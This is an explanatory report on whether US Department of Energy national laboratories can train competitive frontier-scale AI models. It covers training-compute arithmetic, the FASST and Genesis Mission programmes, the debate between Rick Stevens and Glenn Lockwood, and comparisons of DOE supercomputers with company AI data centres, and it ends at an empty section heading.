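# Whether US national laboratories can train competitive frontier-scale AI models

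## What would it mean for a national laboratory to train a frontier-scale model?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, which do research on nuclear weapons, energy and basic science and house some of the world's fastest supercomputers. But the strongest AI models come from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Since 2023, laboratory scientists, senators and two administrations have put forward plans for the laboratories to build large AI models. Some of the planners meant models as large as the companies' ("frontier-scale"), others meant far smaller ones, and they did not always say which. Whether the laboratories can build the models depends a good deal on their size.

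### The laboratories and their computers

The laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill that never became law. The government owns the sites, but contractors run most of them. The University of Chicago, for example, manages Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and the staff there work for the contractor, not the civil service. The laboratories have different specialities and compete for DOE's money, so they are not a single organisation with one budget, as a company is. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a 2026 analysis from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), warns that if DOE concentrates its AI money on a few priorities, some laboratories will gain more than others, and members of Congress from the losing states may object.

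Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first US exascale computer in 2022, able to perform at least 10^18 high-precision arithmetic operations a second. Aurora, at Argonne, followed. Das (2024), in *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy*, counted ten DOE machines that had ranked as the world's most powerful since 1987, and in June 2024 Frontier and Aurora held the top two places. DOE bought these machines mainly for simulation, which traditionally uses numbers precise to about 16 digits. AI training can use much less precise numbers, which the same chips process several times faster. An "exaflop" (10^18 operations a second) of AI computing therefore takes less hardware than an exaflop of scientific computing, and comparisons between DOE's machines and the companies' often overlook this difference.

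A laboratory also cannot use its computer however it likes. Frontier and Aurora are user facilities, which means scientists from universities, companies and other laboratories apply for time on them, and DOE awards it through several programmes. A long training run leaves less time for other research, such as climate modelling or reactor simulation.

### Tokens, parameters and training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how it predicts the next token from the previous ones. In pre-training, the first and usually most data-heavy stage, developers run trillions of tokens through the model, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to make the correct next token more likely. This produces a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data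 that people can adapt to many tasks.

Post-training then turns this raw predictor into something useful. The developers show the model examples worked by experts, or set it tasks that software can grade and reward the successful attempts. If they publish the finished parameters, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. A laboratory can skip the most expensive stage of training by starting from a company's open-weight model. It can then continue the pre-training on scientific text, or fine-tune the model, which is a shorter round of training for one task or field.

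A simple formula gives the approximate cost of pre-training in arithmetic operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each training token: about two (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to correct the model. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22, operations. A computer that sustains ten AI exaflops would finish in about 100 minutes.

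No training run reaches a machine's peak speed. The share it does reach is called utilisation, and at 40 per cent utilisation, sustaining those ten exaflops would require a machine with a peak of 25 exaflops.

A convenient yardstick for frontier scale is 10^26 operations, the level at which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report a training run. *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology* (2024), a slide deck by Rick Stevens, the Argonne computer scientist who has led much of the laboratories' campaign, translates this into ten exaflops for 100 days (about 8.6 × 10^25 operations). Llama 3.1, Meta's large open-weight model from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, which implies roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the yardstick.

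The formula counts only active parameters, meaning those that each token passes through. In a mixture of experts, a common design, these are only some of the model's parameters. A model with a trillion parameters in total but 30 billion active ones, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about one thirty-seventh of the yardstick. The senators behind the 2024 bill defined "frontier AI" to include any model with more than a trillion parameters, so a laboratory could have met their definition with a small fraction of the compute usually associated with the frontier.

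### Three different goals

*FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, Glenn Lockwood's open response to a DOE consultation in late 2024, gives the best account of the confusion. Lockwood had left a DOE laboratory for the AI infrastructure industry, so he knew both sides but worked for one of them. He complained that DOE's experts would present plans for trillion-parameter models on one slide and then, as evidence of success, cite papers on "foundation models for science", which had a few billion parameters and were trained in a couple of hours. He asked DOE to decide which it wanted, because "the two have little overlap". It also helps to divide the trillion-parameter goal in two, which makes three goals in all.

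**A general model that rivals the companies' best** is what most people picture when they hear "frontier", and it is the hardest kind to train. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 54 days on a cluster that Lockwood put at about exascale. He estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would have needed at least three to six months, using the whole machine. Scaled up in proportion, a run of 10^26 operations would take Frontier roughly eight to sixteen months. That is a rough figure for a machine from 2022, and newer ones will be faster, but it explains why Lockwood called the loss to other science "staggering".

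Stevens, who wanted the laboratories to train large models, did not really disagree with Lockwood about the existing machines. His slides called for new computers built for AI so that training would not take time away from the shared ones. He and Lockwood differ over whether the government should buy such computers. Lockwood held that industry already trains at scales beyond DOE's "current or future capabilities". In 2024 the claim was well supported for current capabilities, but for future ones it is a forecast about what Congress will pay for. Roughly, then, the laboratories could not meet this goal on shared machines without shutting out most of their users, and could meet it on a dedicated machine only if someone funds, staffs and keeps replacing it. A single run would not be enough, since a model is competitive only if it performs close to the best available at the time, and companies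 release new ones every few months.

It could mean training **a large language model that is best at science**. David Turk, then deputy energy secretary, described something like this in May 2024 when he asked people to imagine a ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". AuroraGPT, Argonne's own language-model project, also falls into this category.

Lockwood doubted that this goal can be separated from the first. He argued from scaling laws, the observed regularities by which language models improve as their size and training data grow, that a specialised model loses to a larger general one. If that always holds, the best model for science will be the best general model, and a laboratory that cannot achieve the first goal cannot achieve the second. But Lockwood granted that specialised training helps when two models are the same size, so his objection is much weaker for a laboratory that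 starts from a very large open-weight model. Scaling laws in the strict sense also forecast only how well a model predicts the next token on average, which does not settle how well it will interpret, say, neutron-scattering data that no company has ever seen.

Starting from somebody else's open model also takes much less computation. Continuing to pre-train a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of scientific text takes 4.2 × 10^22 operations, less than a two-thousandth of the frontier yardstick. Any of the large DOE machines could do this. It is much less certain that the result would beat the companies' newest models on scientific tasks. That depends on the quality of the open model and on how much the laboratories' data adds.

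**Small scientific foundation models.** The laboratories can clearly train small scientific foundation models, which fit comfortably on their computers, and they hold much of the data. Many of these models do not handle language. MACE-MP-0, one of Stevens's examples, predicts how atoms behave in anything from batteries to ice, and its developers trained it on the Materials Project, a public database of computed material properties. In slides from March 2026, DOE listed work already under way on foundation models for magnetic fusion, for imaging with light and neutrons, and for the power grid. IFP's analysts also found, from DOE's own descriptions of its research challenges, that many of those challenges will need purpose-built models because off-the-shelf language models will not suffice.

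Success with small models is still weak evidence that a laboratory can train large ones. Training a two-billion-parameter fusion model shows that a team understands fusion data, but it doesn't require keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for three months. Stevens's deck somewhat conflates the two by using both GPT-4 (which he put at about 1.8 trillion parameters) and small models of proteins and materials as examples of what foundation models can do, though he did note that models other than language models scale differently. The Senate bill, by contrast, defined a foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, which would have excluded most of the scientific models that the laboratories can most easily build.

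### From the 2023 pitch to the Genesis Mission

The campaign grew out of workshops that drew more than 1,300 researchers. In the summer of 2023 laboratory staff published a 200-page report on AI for science, energy and security, and *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) describes how they presented it to Congress. The staff proposed six areas of work, from software engineering to self-running laboratories. One was new foundation models for science and national security, which the staff thought would require a "moonshot" level of effort. They presented the initiative as a successor to the $1.8 billion project that had produced the exascale computers, and Stevens told senators that it could be several times larger or more. DOE itself had not yet taken a position, and Congress was considering a 5 per cent cut to the department's computing research programme.

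DOE adopted the idea on 7 May 2024 as Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), the president's budget request was $455 million, and Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist, thought the programme would need tens of billions over five years. Helena Fu, the DOE official in charge of emerging technologies, distinguished it from chatbots that write essays and give travel tips, which ruled out the first goal, at least in its purest form.

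Stevens's plan from the same month was nonetheless large. He proposed three domain models in fiscal year 2026, rising to twelve a year by 2030, in fields such as nuclear security, biology and particle physics. The laboratories would prepare 1,000 trillion tokens of data over five years, compared with the roughly 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. He wanted 2,000 full-time staff and, within a few years, 200 AI exaflops for training. Training ten models a year at 10^26 operations each would require about 32 exaflops running continuously, or 16 per cent of that capacity. His models would therefore have been specialised in subject, but each could have been frontier-scale in compute. That puts them closer to the second goal than to the small models the laboratories were then producing.

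Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the bill to establish FASST on 10 July 2024. It would have provided $2.4 billion a year (Dabbs, 2024, *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*), or $12 billion over the planned five years. The amended text would have given DOE three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models and required it to hire and train at least 500 researchers. The Senate energy committee sent the bill to the full chamber on 21 November, six weeks before that Congress ended, but it went no further. FASST still had no funding in November, according to Lockwood, and it lapsed after the Biden administration left office. IFP concluded that it never got beyond planning.

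The Genesis Mission replaced it. President Trump signed the executive order on 24 November 2025, aiming to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order put DOE in charge of linking its supercomputers, data and laboratories into one secure platform, and Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* reported that the platform would be able to train foundation models and run AI agents. But training models is only one part of Genesis. DOE later named 26 challenges, including fusion power, water forecasts and digitising old nuclear records.

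Funding has been smaller and more scattered than FASST's sponsors wanted. DOE awarded $320 million for the platform and in 2026 invited bids for another $294 million, together about a quarter of what the Senate bill would have provided in a single year. Most of this came out of existing budgets, according to IFP. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) brought in more than 15 agencies, but the $5 billion figure includes research awards across the government and is not a budget for training models. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs Genesis, told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the programme needs more appropriations and its own law to last. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) records that by November he was also rejecting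 reports that his office had diverted research funds to Genesis.

A large open model entered the programme on 7 August 2026. *U.S. Department of Energy Launches the Genesis Open Models Initiative* (2026) announced a series of open-weight foundation models for science, starting with Genesis-Science-1, which DOE is developing with the American company Arcee. This is the second goal again, but the work is divided differently from how Stevens sketched it in 2024. On the initiative's website, which Argonne hosts, DOE asked universities, laboratories and companies for scientific text and code to use in pre-training, and for expert demonstrations, marked tasks and tests to use afterwards. Applicants with pre-training data had one week to apply, and those selected had two more weeks to deliver it.

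## Why do some want the laboratories to train their own models, and why do others object?

DOE shares the work on Genesis-Science-1 with a company, an arrangement that falls between two positions debated since 2023. Laboratory leaders held that science and national security need models built by the government itself. Critics replied that companies will keep building better models, so the laboratories should adapt those instead. Many of the arguments concern issues other than training, such as who keeps a copy of the model or who knows what went into it.

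### The case for training

*Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), a statement to the Senate energy committee, gives three reasons why the government should not rely only on commercial systems like GPT-4. First, Stevens said companies would never train their models deeply on the laboratories' scientific data, which he thought far larger than any existing training set. Second, he said scientists running reactors or analysing experiments need to know what data a model learned from and be able to check its outputs in bulk. Third, some work uses national security data that cannot leave a closed computer system, so the model has to be brought into that system. He still wanted researchers to use commercial systems as much as possible, wherever they are the best tool and the work is not sensitive.

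Stevens wanted the laboratories to become a primary developer of models for science and security, through an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected that a single scientific foundation model could serve hundreds or thousands of applications. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he also told a DOE advisory committee that his pitch to Congress was that only DOE and its nuclear security agency could really advance this kind of research.

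In *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), DOE also argued from public purpose, promising AI "for the public good" and holding that the government must develop its own capabilities. In its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024), DOE stated its aim to build the world's most powerful integrated scientific models. One supporter, in a statement published by the Federation of American Scientists, wanted these models to be open as well as secure. Unlike a company, which has to build what it can sell, DOE could in principle build models for a field with few paying customers and give them away.

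Argonne National Laboratory pursued its AuroraGPT project partly to learn how to build models. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes the project as a pilot for developing methods that scientists could use to build a model from beginning to end, at sizes from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. According to Argonne's *Project Overview*, the project's leaders wanted each model to be useful to scientists and to provide knowledge that would help in designing the next one. On this view, even a mediocre model may be worth building, because the staff who built it understand the technology better than people who have only used it.

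The Genesis Mission kept much of this but softened the claim to independence. In December 2025 Gil told the House that DOE was "uniquely positioned" to lead (Department of Energy, 2025). In June 2026 he listed frontier models tailored to science among the most important measures of the mission's progress, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. But someone else could still pre-train those models, and other Genesis staff have leaned towards that approach. Bremer (2026) showed a workshop slides with the lines "DOE starts where industry stops" and "We must not do this alone". Grisham (2026) described the models effort as combining industry's frontier capability with DOE's expertise. Stevens, the leading advocate of laboratory training, is now deputy technical director of the mission, which relies heavily on companies.

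### Lockwood's objections

Glenn Lockwood heard Stevens speak at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg in May 2024 and summarised the talk in *ISC’24 recap* (2024). By his account, Stevens argued that science needs its own trillion-parameter models, that training them takes a large number of chips, and that the government should therefore provide $25 billion. Lockwood was unconvinced. He thought Stevens had skipped the basic question of what such a model would do that GPT-4 or Claude could not. He also asked whether, if the existing models were weak at science, the companies that had built them would make better use of a billion federal dollars than government scientists starting from scratch. Stevens had presented the consultation with 1,300 researchers as a strength, but Lockwood took it as a sign that by the time the laboratories agreed on a plan, it would be years out of date.

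In his response to DOE that November, Lockwood turned these complaints into a more general argument, starting from the claim that industry now sets the pace. He pointed out that four customers had recently supplied almost half of the quarterly revenue of NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, and that each was buying more than DOE's computing programmes could afford. DOE can no longer shape the market for large computers by being its most demanding buyer, as it once did. People inside the laboratories have reached similar conclusions. In *From Leader to Fast Follower* (2025), Gary Grider, a computing leader at Los Alamos, argued that scientific computing in general, not just work on models, would become a follower of an industry with "godlike funding". The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) also concedes that industry may lead in large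 language models, though it is otherwise enthusiastic about DOE's prospects.

This is a good argument against any plan for DOE to lead the field. It is weaker against a plan to build a model good enough for a purpose companies neglect, because a follower can copy published methods and avoid other people's expensive mistakes. The size of the laboratories' lag would matter more than its existence.

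Lockwood's complaint that DOE confuses trillion-parameter models with small scientific ones is fair, though it doesn't show that either kind is a bad idea. He also preferred the small ones for a practical reason. A trillion-parameter model may need dozens of top-end chips to produce a single answer, so most university groups couldn't run one, while the largest image-based scientific model he had seen at the conference would probably fit on one desktop graphics card. (A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic for each token but not the memory needed, because all the parameters still have to be available.) He "cynically" suspected that the real purpose of large language models for science was to justify buying chips, but the only evidence he offered was how well this fitted the talks.

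The most damaging objection to Stevens's plan, if it held everywhere, is that specialised models lose to larger general ones. Some evidence from science supports it. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes a test of 4,425 multiple-choice questions that a Google model wrote from astronomy review articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general commercial model, scored highest. But the questions were about published text, where general models are strongest, and the best models were already close to full marks. We can't infer much from it about X-ray diffraction patterns or electron microscope images, which the National Academies' committee thought DOE should combine with text, simulations and classified records.

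Lockwood has since undermined part of the claim himself. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), he described a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, at about 15 times the price per token of its mainstream model, and withdrew that July. OpenAI had won far more praise for its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Lockwood inferred from circumstantial evidence that the reasoning model had needed a smaller and older computer. He concluded that the scaling laws had failed at about this point and that better methods now mattered more than size.

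"Failed" is probably too strong a word for the scaling laws. One disappointing product is not a clean test, and the laws could have correctly predicted how well the model guessed the next token even though its users were unimpressed. Still, if size matters less than Lockwood thought in 2024, a smaller specialised model has a better chance against a larger general one, and DOE's shortage of chips is less of a handicap. That doesn't prove Stevens right, because the companies also employ most of the people who devise better methods.

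### Who stands to gain

Lockwood worked for Microsoft when he wrote both of his 2024 criticisms. Microsoft had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, and it would plausibly have gained if the laboratories had bought access to industry's models instead of building rivals. He was open about this, writing that his views were his own and that anything resembling "corporate shilling" was coincidental, or at most reflected his choice to work at places whose opinions he shared. He has since moved to VAST Data, which also sells to the AI industry. But his advice has not always favoured his employers. He recommended small models that need little hardware, and in 2026 he played down the need for the kind of giant cluster he had worked on at Microsoft.

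Stevens also has an interest, since he runs computing research at Argonne and leads AuroraGPT, and much of the money he asked for could have gone to his own laboratory. It seems fairer to judge both men's arguments by the evidence than to dismiss either for his job. Others share each man's view. The Foundation for American Innovation, for instance, advised DOE in *a response to partnerships for transformational artificial intelligence models* that fine-tuned language and reasoning models are the best foundation for scientific ones, which is close to Lockwood's position.

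*Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, by three veterans of scientific computing, Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, takes a position between the two. It argues that scientists should use what the AI industry builds while the government invests in new foundations. It also calls for a national effort to rival the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Lockwood objected to that comparison in *HPC In An AI World*, his notes on their argument, because those projects ended once a defined amount of work was done, and computing has no such end. The same objection applies to Stevens's Manhattan Project comparison in 2023, since a laboratory that trained the best scientific model in the world would have to do it again a year or so later.

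### Using, holding, owning and training

Much of the case for training depends on what a laboratory can do with a model once it exists. A scientist who uses a commercial model over the internet sends questions to the company's computers and does not get a copy of the model. A laboratory **holds** a model if it has a copy of the trained parameters, usually called the weights, on machines it controls. It **owns** a model if it also has the legal right to change it, share it and keep it permanently. An open-weight licence gives everyone many of those rights, while a contract for a closed model may give very few. Holding and owning a model do not depend on who trained it. DOE could pay a company to train a model and take the rights to it, or a laboratory could help train one that its partner then owns.

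The laboratories already host many models they did not train. In September 2025 Argonne's researchers could use about 30 models on the laboratory's own computers, according to Thakur's slides, including models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba. Only four were versions of AuroraGPT. Los Alamos has gone further by working with OpenAI and NVIDIA to put closed models on its own hardware, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*.

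**Control over versions** requires only a copy of the model's weights. OpenAI withdrew its very large model after five months, so any scientist who had built an analysis around it could no longer rerun that analysis. A laboratory with its own copy could have kept that version running for years. The weights are also enough to reproduce a result, at least if that means giving the same model the same input under the same settings. Reproducing the model itself is much harder because it also requires the training data, software and computing power.

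The strongest argument for training at a laboratory is **knowledge of the training data**. If a model proposes a new battery material and nobody can search its training data, nobody can be sure that it did not recall the material from an obscure paper. Fine-tuning doesn't fix this, because the original data stays unknown. But the laboratory does not have to do the pre-training itself if another developer publishes the full data, as some do. Training at a laboratory also would not make the data fully known. AuroraGPT's general text included Dolma, a public collection of about 2 trillion tokens. Staff can search it, but it is too large for anyone to read in full.

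Even a complete record of the data would not explain why a model gave a particular answer. The laboratories complained in their 2023 report that the "black box" nature of AI models makes their results hard to validate, and a model trained at Argonne would be just as opaque. It is often easier to check the answer. At the Hamburg conference, Lockwood heard Frank Noé of Microsoft Research describe models that propose shapes for biological molecules, which a physics-based model then tests for plausibility. Scientists can work this way without trusting the model or knowing its history, but the approach helps less when an operator needs an answer immediately and has no independent test.

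Classified work requires a model inside the closed system, and Los Alamos's arrangement with OpenAI suggests that a company can agree to let a weapons laboratory run its models on the laboratory's own machine. If the laboratory also wants the model to learn from classified data, through continued pre-training or fine-tuning, it needs permission and the technical means to modify the weights there. FedScoop reported that Gil said Genesis will use some open-weight models and some classified ones that staff will treat like sensitive data. A classified model could easily begin as an open one. The laboratory needs to train a model from scratch only if its security staff cannot accept any outside model, perhaps because they fear that someone has planted hidden behaviour in it.

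**Independence from vendors** is harder to obtain by holding weights. A company cannot withdraw a model that a laboratory has already downloaded, but it does not have to release the next one, and the old model soon falls behind. Being able to train a replacement would therefore give the laboratory some protection, but not full independence. According to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers*, Argonne's planned Solstice machine will have 100,000 NVIDIA chips, and Oracle is a partner in the project. A laboratory that trained on it would rely less on OpenAI or Meta and more on NVIDIA. The alternative Lockwood suggested and preferred is distillation, in which a laboratory trains a small model on high-quality examples generated by a company's large one, but this too requires the company's continued permission.

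**Public purpose** is a reason for the government to pay for models that the market will not supply, but it leaves open whether DOE should train them, commission them, or adapt existing ones and publish the result. When the security expert Bruce Schneier called for government-built foundation models, Lockwood replied in *government's role in AI*, a set of working notes, that this would be ideal but practical hurdles made it untenable. He accepts that government has a special interest in AI for science and in making AI safe and trustworthy, and he thought AI governance was the most compelling part of FASST. Stevens likewise saw DOE as a "trusted neutral party" that could assess the risks of companies' models. That role conflicts somewhat with his hope that the laboratories would also become a leading developer, because a developer is not a neutral judge of its competitors.

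### How much training does it take to learn?

Expertise differs from the other aims because a laboratory can't get it by downloading a model. According to Thakur's slides, the AuroraGPT team had to work out how to divide a model among Aurora's Intel chips when most existing software was written for NVIDIA's, how to save the model's state regularly without slowing the run, and how to spot a sudden jump in its errors and choose an earlier state to restart from. They also had to extract clean text from millions of scientific PDFs and remove the duplicates. Someone who has only fine-tuned a finished model may never face most of these problems.

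However, they do not require a frontier-scale run. Argonne planned to start pre-training at about 7 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 yardstick. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility expects the project to let Aurora's users train models from scratch and fine-tune existing ones. The project has taken a small share of the machine's time and has already been useful. The facility reports that early runs have helped the team find and overcome instabilities, and that one finished model gives users a framework for deploying off-the-shelf language models.

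Some lessons appear only at the largest scale. Lockwood describes training on a giant cluster, where brand-new parts fail in ways nobody has documented and specialists keep watch around the clock for weeks. A small run will not prepare a team for that. But the laboratories need this skill mainly if they have already decided to train at the frontier, so it is a weak reason for deciding to do so. A better argument is that the government needs some people who can judge what companies tell it about their largest models. It could also get these people by hiring from the companies or lending staff to them, if it can compete for such people at all.

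Lockwood comes surprisingly close to the Argonne view. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had produced a strong reasoning model with relatively few chips, and he took this as evidence that talent can partly make up for a lack of hardware. He urged governments to worry less about chip counts and more about the innovators who were leaving. A modest training programme might help to keep them.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

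Both sides want scientists to use commercial models and think the laboratories should build small scientific models. They disagree about whether the laboratories should also train large language models for science, mostly because they make different predictions, which someone could check.

Stevens expects training on the laboratories' data to produce abilities that general models lack, while Lockwood expects the next general model to catch up. The AuroraGPT team set out to test part of this disagreement by measuring how much adding full scientific papers and structured datasets to ordinary web text improves a model. If a laboratory could get the same gain by training a finished open-weight model further on its data, it would have little reason to start from scratch except to know everything the model was trained on.

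The plan to adapt outside models depends on companies continuing to release strong weights, or to let laboratories hold closed ones on terms that allow real modification. No one can guarantee this access for the next ten years, and if it ended, the laboratories would need any training skills they had let lapse.

The remaining disagreement is about speed. Stevens assumed that with enough money DOE could assemble the machines and staff in time to matter. Lockwood thinks DOE plans and buys too slowly to finish a model before it is outdated, and that more money alone would not change that.

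## Do the laboratories have enough computing power?

The laboratories nearly have enough computing power for a single training run. Frontier could carry out 10^26 operations in about eight months if it ran nothing else, and Argonne's planned Solstice machine could do so in about two weeks. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. But a developer also needs chips for the experiments before the run, the work that follows it, and the next model a few months later. DOE has very little capacity for all of this. Its three exascale computers have roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and AI companies expand their largest sites much faster than DOE replaces its machines.

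### Why the TOP500 ranking misleads

People usually compare supercomputers by the TOP500, a list published twice a year. To enter, a computing centre runs a standard program that solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit numbers (about 16 digits) and submits the speed. In the November 2025 list, El Capitan, the nuclear weapons machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, scored about 1.8 exaflops, Frontier 1.35 and Aurora 1.0.

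Simulations need all those digits because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Training tolerates larger rounding errors because each adjustment to the parameters is based on a small sample of text and is noisy anyway. So 16-bit numbers are usually precise enough, even though the most common format has only two or three digits. A circuit that multiplies short numbers also takes up much less of the chip, so designers can fit in many more of them.

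Chips differ in how much faster they run at 16 bits than at 64, so the TOP500's 64-bit ranking is a poor guide to AI computing power. By their makers' ratings, the AMD chips in Frontier are four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, and those in El Capitan eight times. The ratio is about 15 for NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and about 60 for its successor, the GB200. The next version, the GB300, has roughly the same 16-bit speed as the GB200 but only about a thirtieth of its 64-bit speed. SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Memphis has about 330,000 GB300s. Together they would reach less than half an exaflop on the TOP500's 64-bit measure, well behind Aurora, but their peak 16-bit speed is more than 800 exaflops. Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, and SpaceX has no reason to enter such a machine.

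Vendors' figures, by contrast, are too high. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reported "up to 2,200 exaflops of AI performance" for Solstice and its smaller companion Equinox, which will have 110,000 chips between them. That is 20,000 trillion operations a second for each chip, which is NVIDIA's rating for 4-bit numbers with a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications by zero. At 16 bits and without the shortcut, the rating falls to an eighth of that. Solstice alone therefore has 2,000 exaflops by the vendor's measure, 250 by the 16-bit measure AI developers use, and about 4 by the TOP500's. The figures below all use 16-bit arithmetic without shortcuts.

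### How long would a run take?

The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the product of the machine's peak speed and its utilisation. A utilisation of 35 per cent is a reasonable assumption because Meta seems to have achieved about that with Llama 3.1. The company reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations and about 31 million chip-hours on H100s, which implies about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, compared with a rated peak of 989 trillion.

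Frontier has about 37,600 AI chips, each rated at 383 trillion operations a second, for a total of 14.4 exaflops. At 35 per cent of that peak, it would sustain 5 exaflops, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take 230 days.

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of company sites from satellite images, permits and company filings, and states it in H100-equivalents. It defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single H100, so a million of them make about 1,000 exaflops at 16 bits. Its estimates are 1.11 million for Colossus 2 (*Colossus 2*, 2026), 818,000 for the Indiana site that Anthropic uses (*Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, 2026), and 764,000 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). The chip counts for the two Argonne machines come from Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful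 new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

| Machine | AI chips | Peak 16-bit speed (exaflops) | Status in late 2026 | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (Oak Ridge) | about 37,600 AMD MI250X | 14 | running | 230 |
| Aurora (Argonne) | about 63,700 Intel Max | 53 | running | 62 on paper |
| El Capitan (Livermore) | about 44,500 AMD MI300A | 44 | running, classified work | 76 on paper |
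| Lux (Oak Ridge) | AMD MI355X | 2.5 per thousand chips | running | depends on chip count |
| Equinox (Argonne) | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | 23–25 | due in first half of 2026 | 132–147 |
| Solstice (Argonne) | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | 225–250 | announced October 2025 | 13–15 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 764,000 H100-equivalents | about 760 | running, still growing | 4 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic, Amazon) | 818,000 H100-equivalents | about 810 | running, still growing | 4 |
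| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1.11 million H100-equivalents | about 1,100 | running, still growing | 3 |

The ranges for Solstice and Equinox come from NVIDIA rating different versions of the Blackwell chip at 2,250 or 2,500 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI's figures support the higher rating. Colossus 2 opened with about 110,000 GB200 chips, which Epoch AI counts as equivalent to 278,000 H100s. That works out to about 2,500 trillion operations a second per GB200 chip.

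The estimates for Aurora and El Capitan are probably too optimistic. Aurora is rated at almost four times Frontier's speed and El Capitan at three times. But the organisers of the TOP500 also publish results for a test that allows machines to do most of the work in low-precision arithmetic, and in 2025 Aurora was only about 2 per cent faster than Frontier on it, and El Capitan less than 50 per cent faster. The test involves solving equations, not training a model, but the results suggest that the ratings may overstate how much faster the two machines would be in practice. It would be safer to assume that Aurora needs somewhere between two months and the eight estimated for Frontier.

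The two newest DOE machines are harder to assess. In *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, Amir (2026) described Lux in late November as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. Matching Frontier would take about 5,700 of Lux's chips. NVIDIA (2025) had expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, so if the Genesis label covers both machines, Equinox is late. Solstice had no date when DOE announced it, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. Until Solstice arrives, the only DOE machines that could attempt a run of this size are ones other scientists already use.

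The figures for company sites are rough too. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about four-fifths of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch ranks New Carlisle first at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and Abilene at 824. New Carlisle uses more power than Colossus 2 for less computing because Amazon's chips there are less efficient. Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan together drew under 100 megawatts during their TOP500 tests. An error of 40 per cent would hardly matter when Colossus 2 has more than 70 times Frontier's speed. However, companies don't normally give a whole site to one run, so nobody is training a model in three days at Colossus 2.

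### The Llama comparison

Llama 3.1 can be used to check this because Meta published so much about it. At 35 per cent utilisation, Frontier would have needed 87 days to train the 405-billion-parameter version, which is near the bottom of Lockwood's estimate of three to six months "at minimum". Six months would correspond to a utilisation of about 17 per cent, which is not unreasonable for a team using unfamiliar chips.

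He compared this with the 54 days he thought Meta's run had taken, which makes Frontier look slower by comparison than it is. In Meta's paper, 54 days is the length of a period in which engineers logged interruptions, not the length of the run. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, and 31 million chip-hours on that many chips comes to at least 78 days. Those chips have a combined peak of about 16 exaflops at 16 bits, slightly more than Frontier's 14, so Frontier should have taken slightly longer than Meta did, which matches the calculation. In raw speed, DOE in 2024 already owned a machine in the same class as the one that trained that year's best open-weight model. Whether its staff could have kept the machine working at 35 per cent for three months depends on the software and the network as well as the chips.

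But Lockwood was right that DOE could not have spared the machine, and Meta had many more chips than it used for Llama.

### How much computing do the strongest models take?

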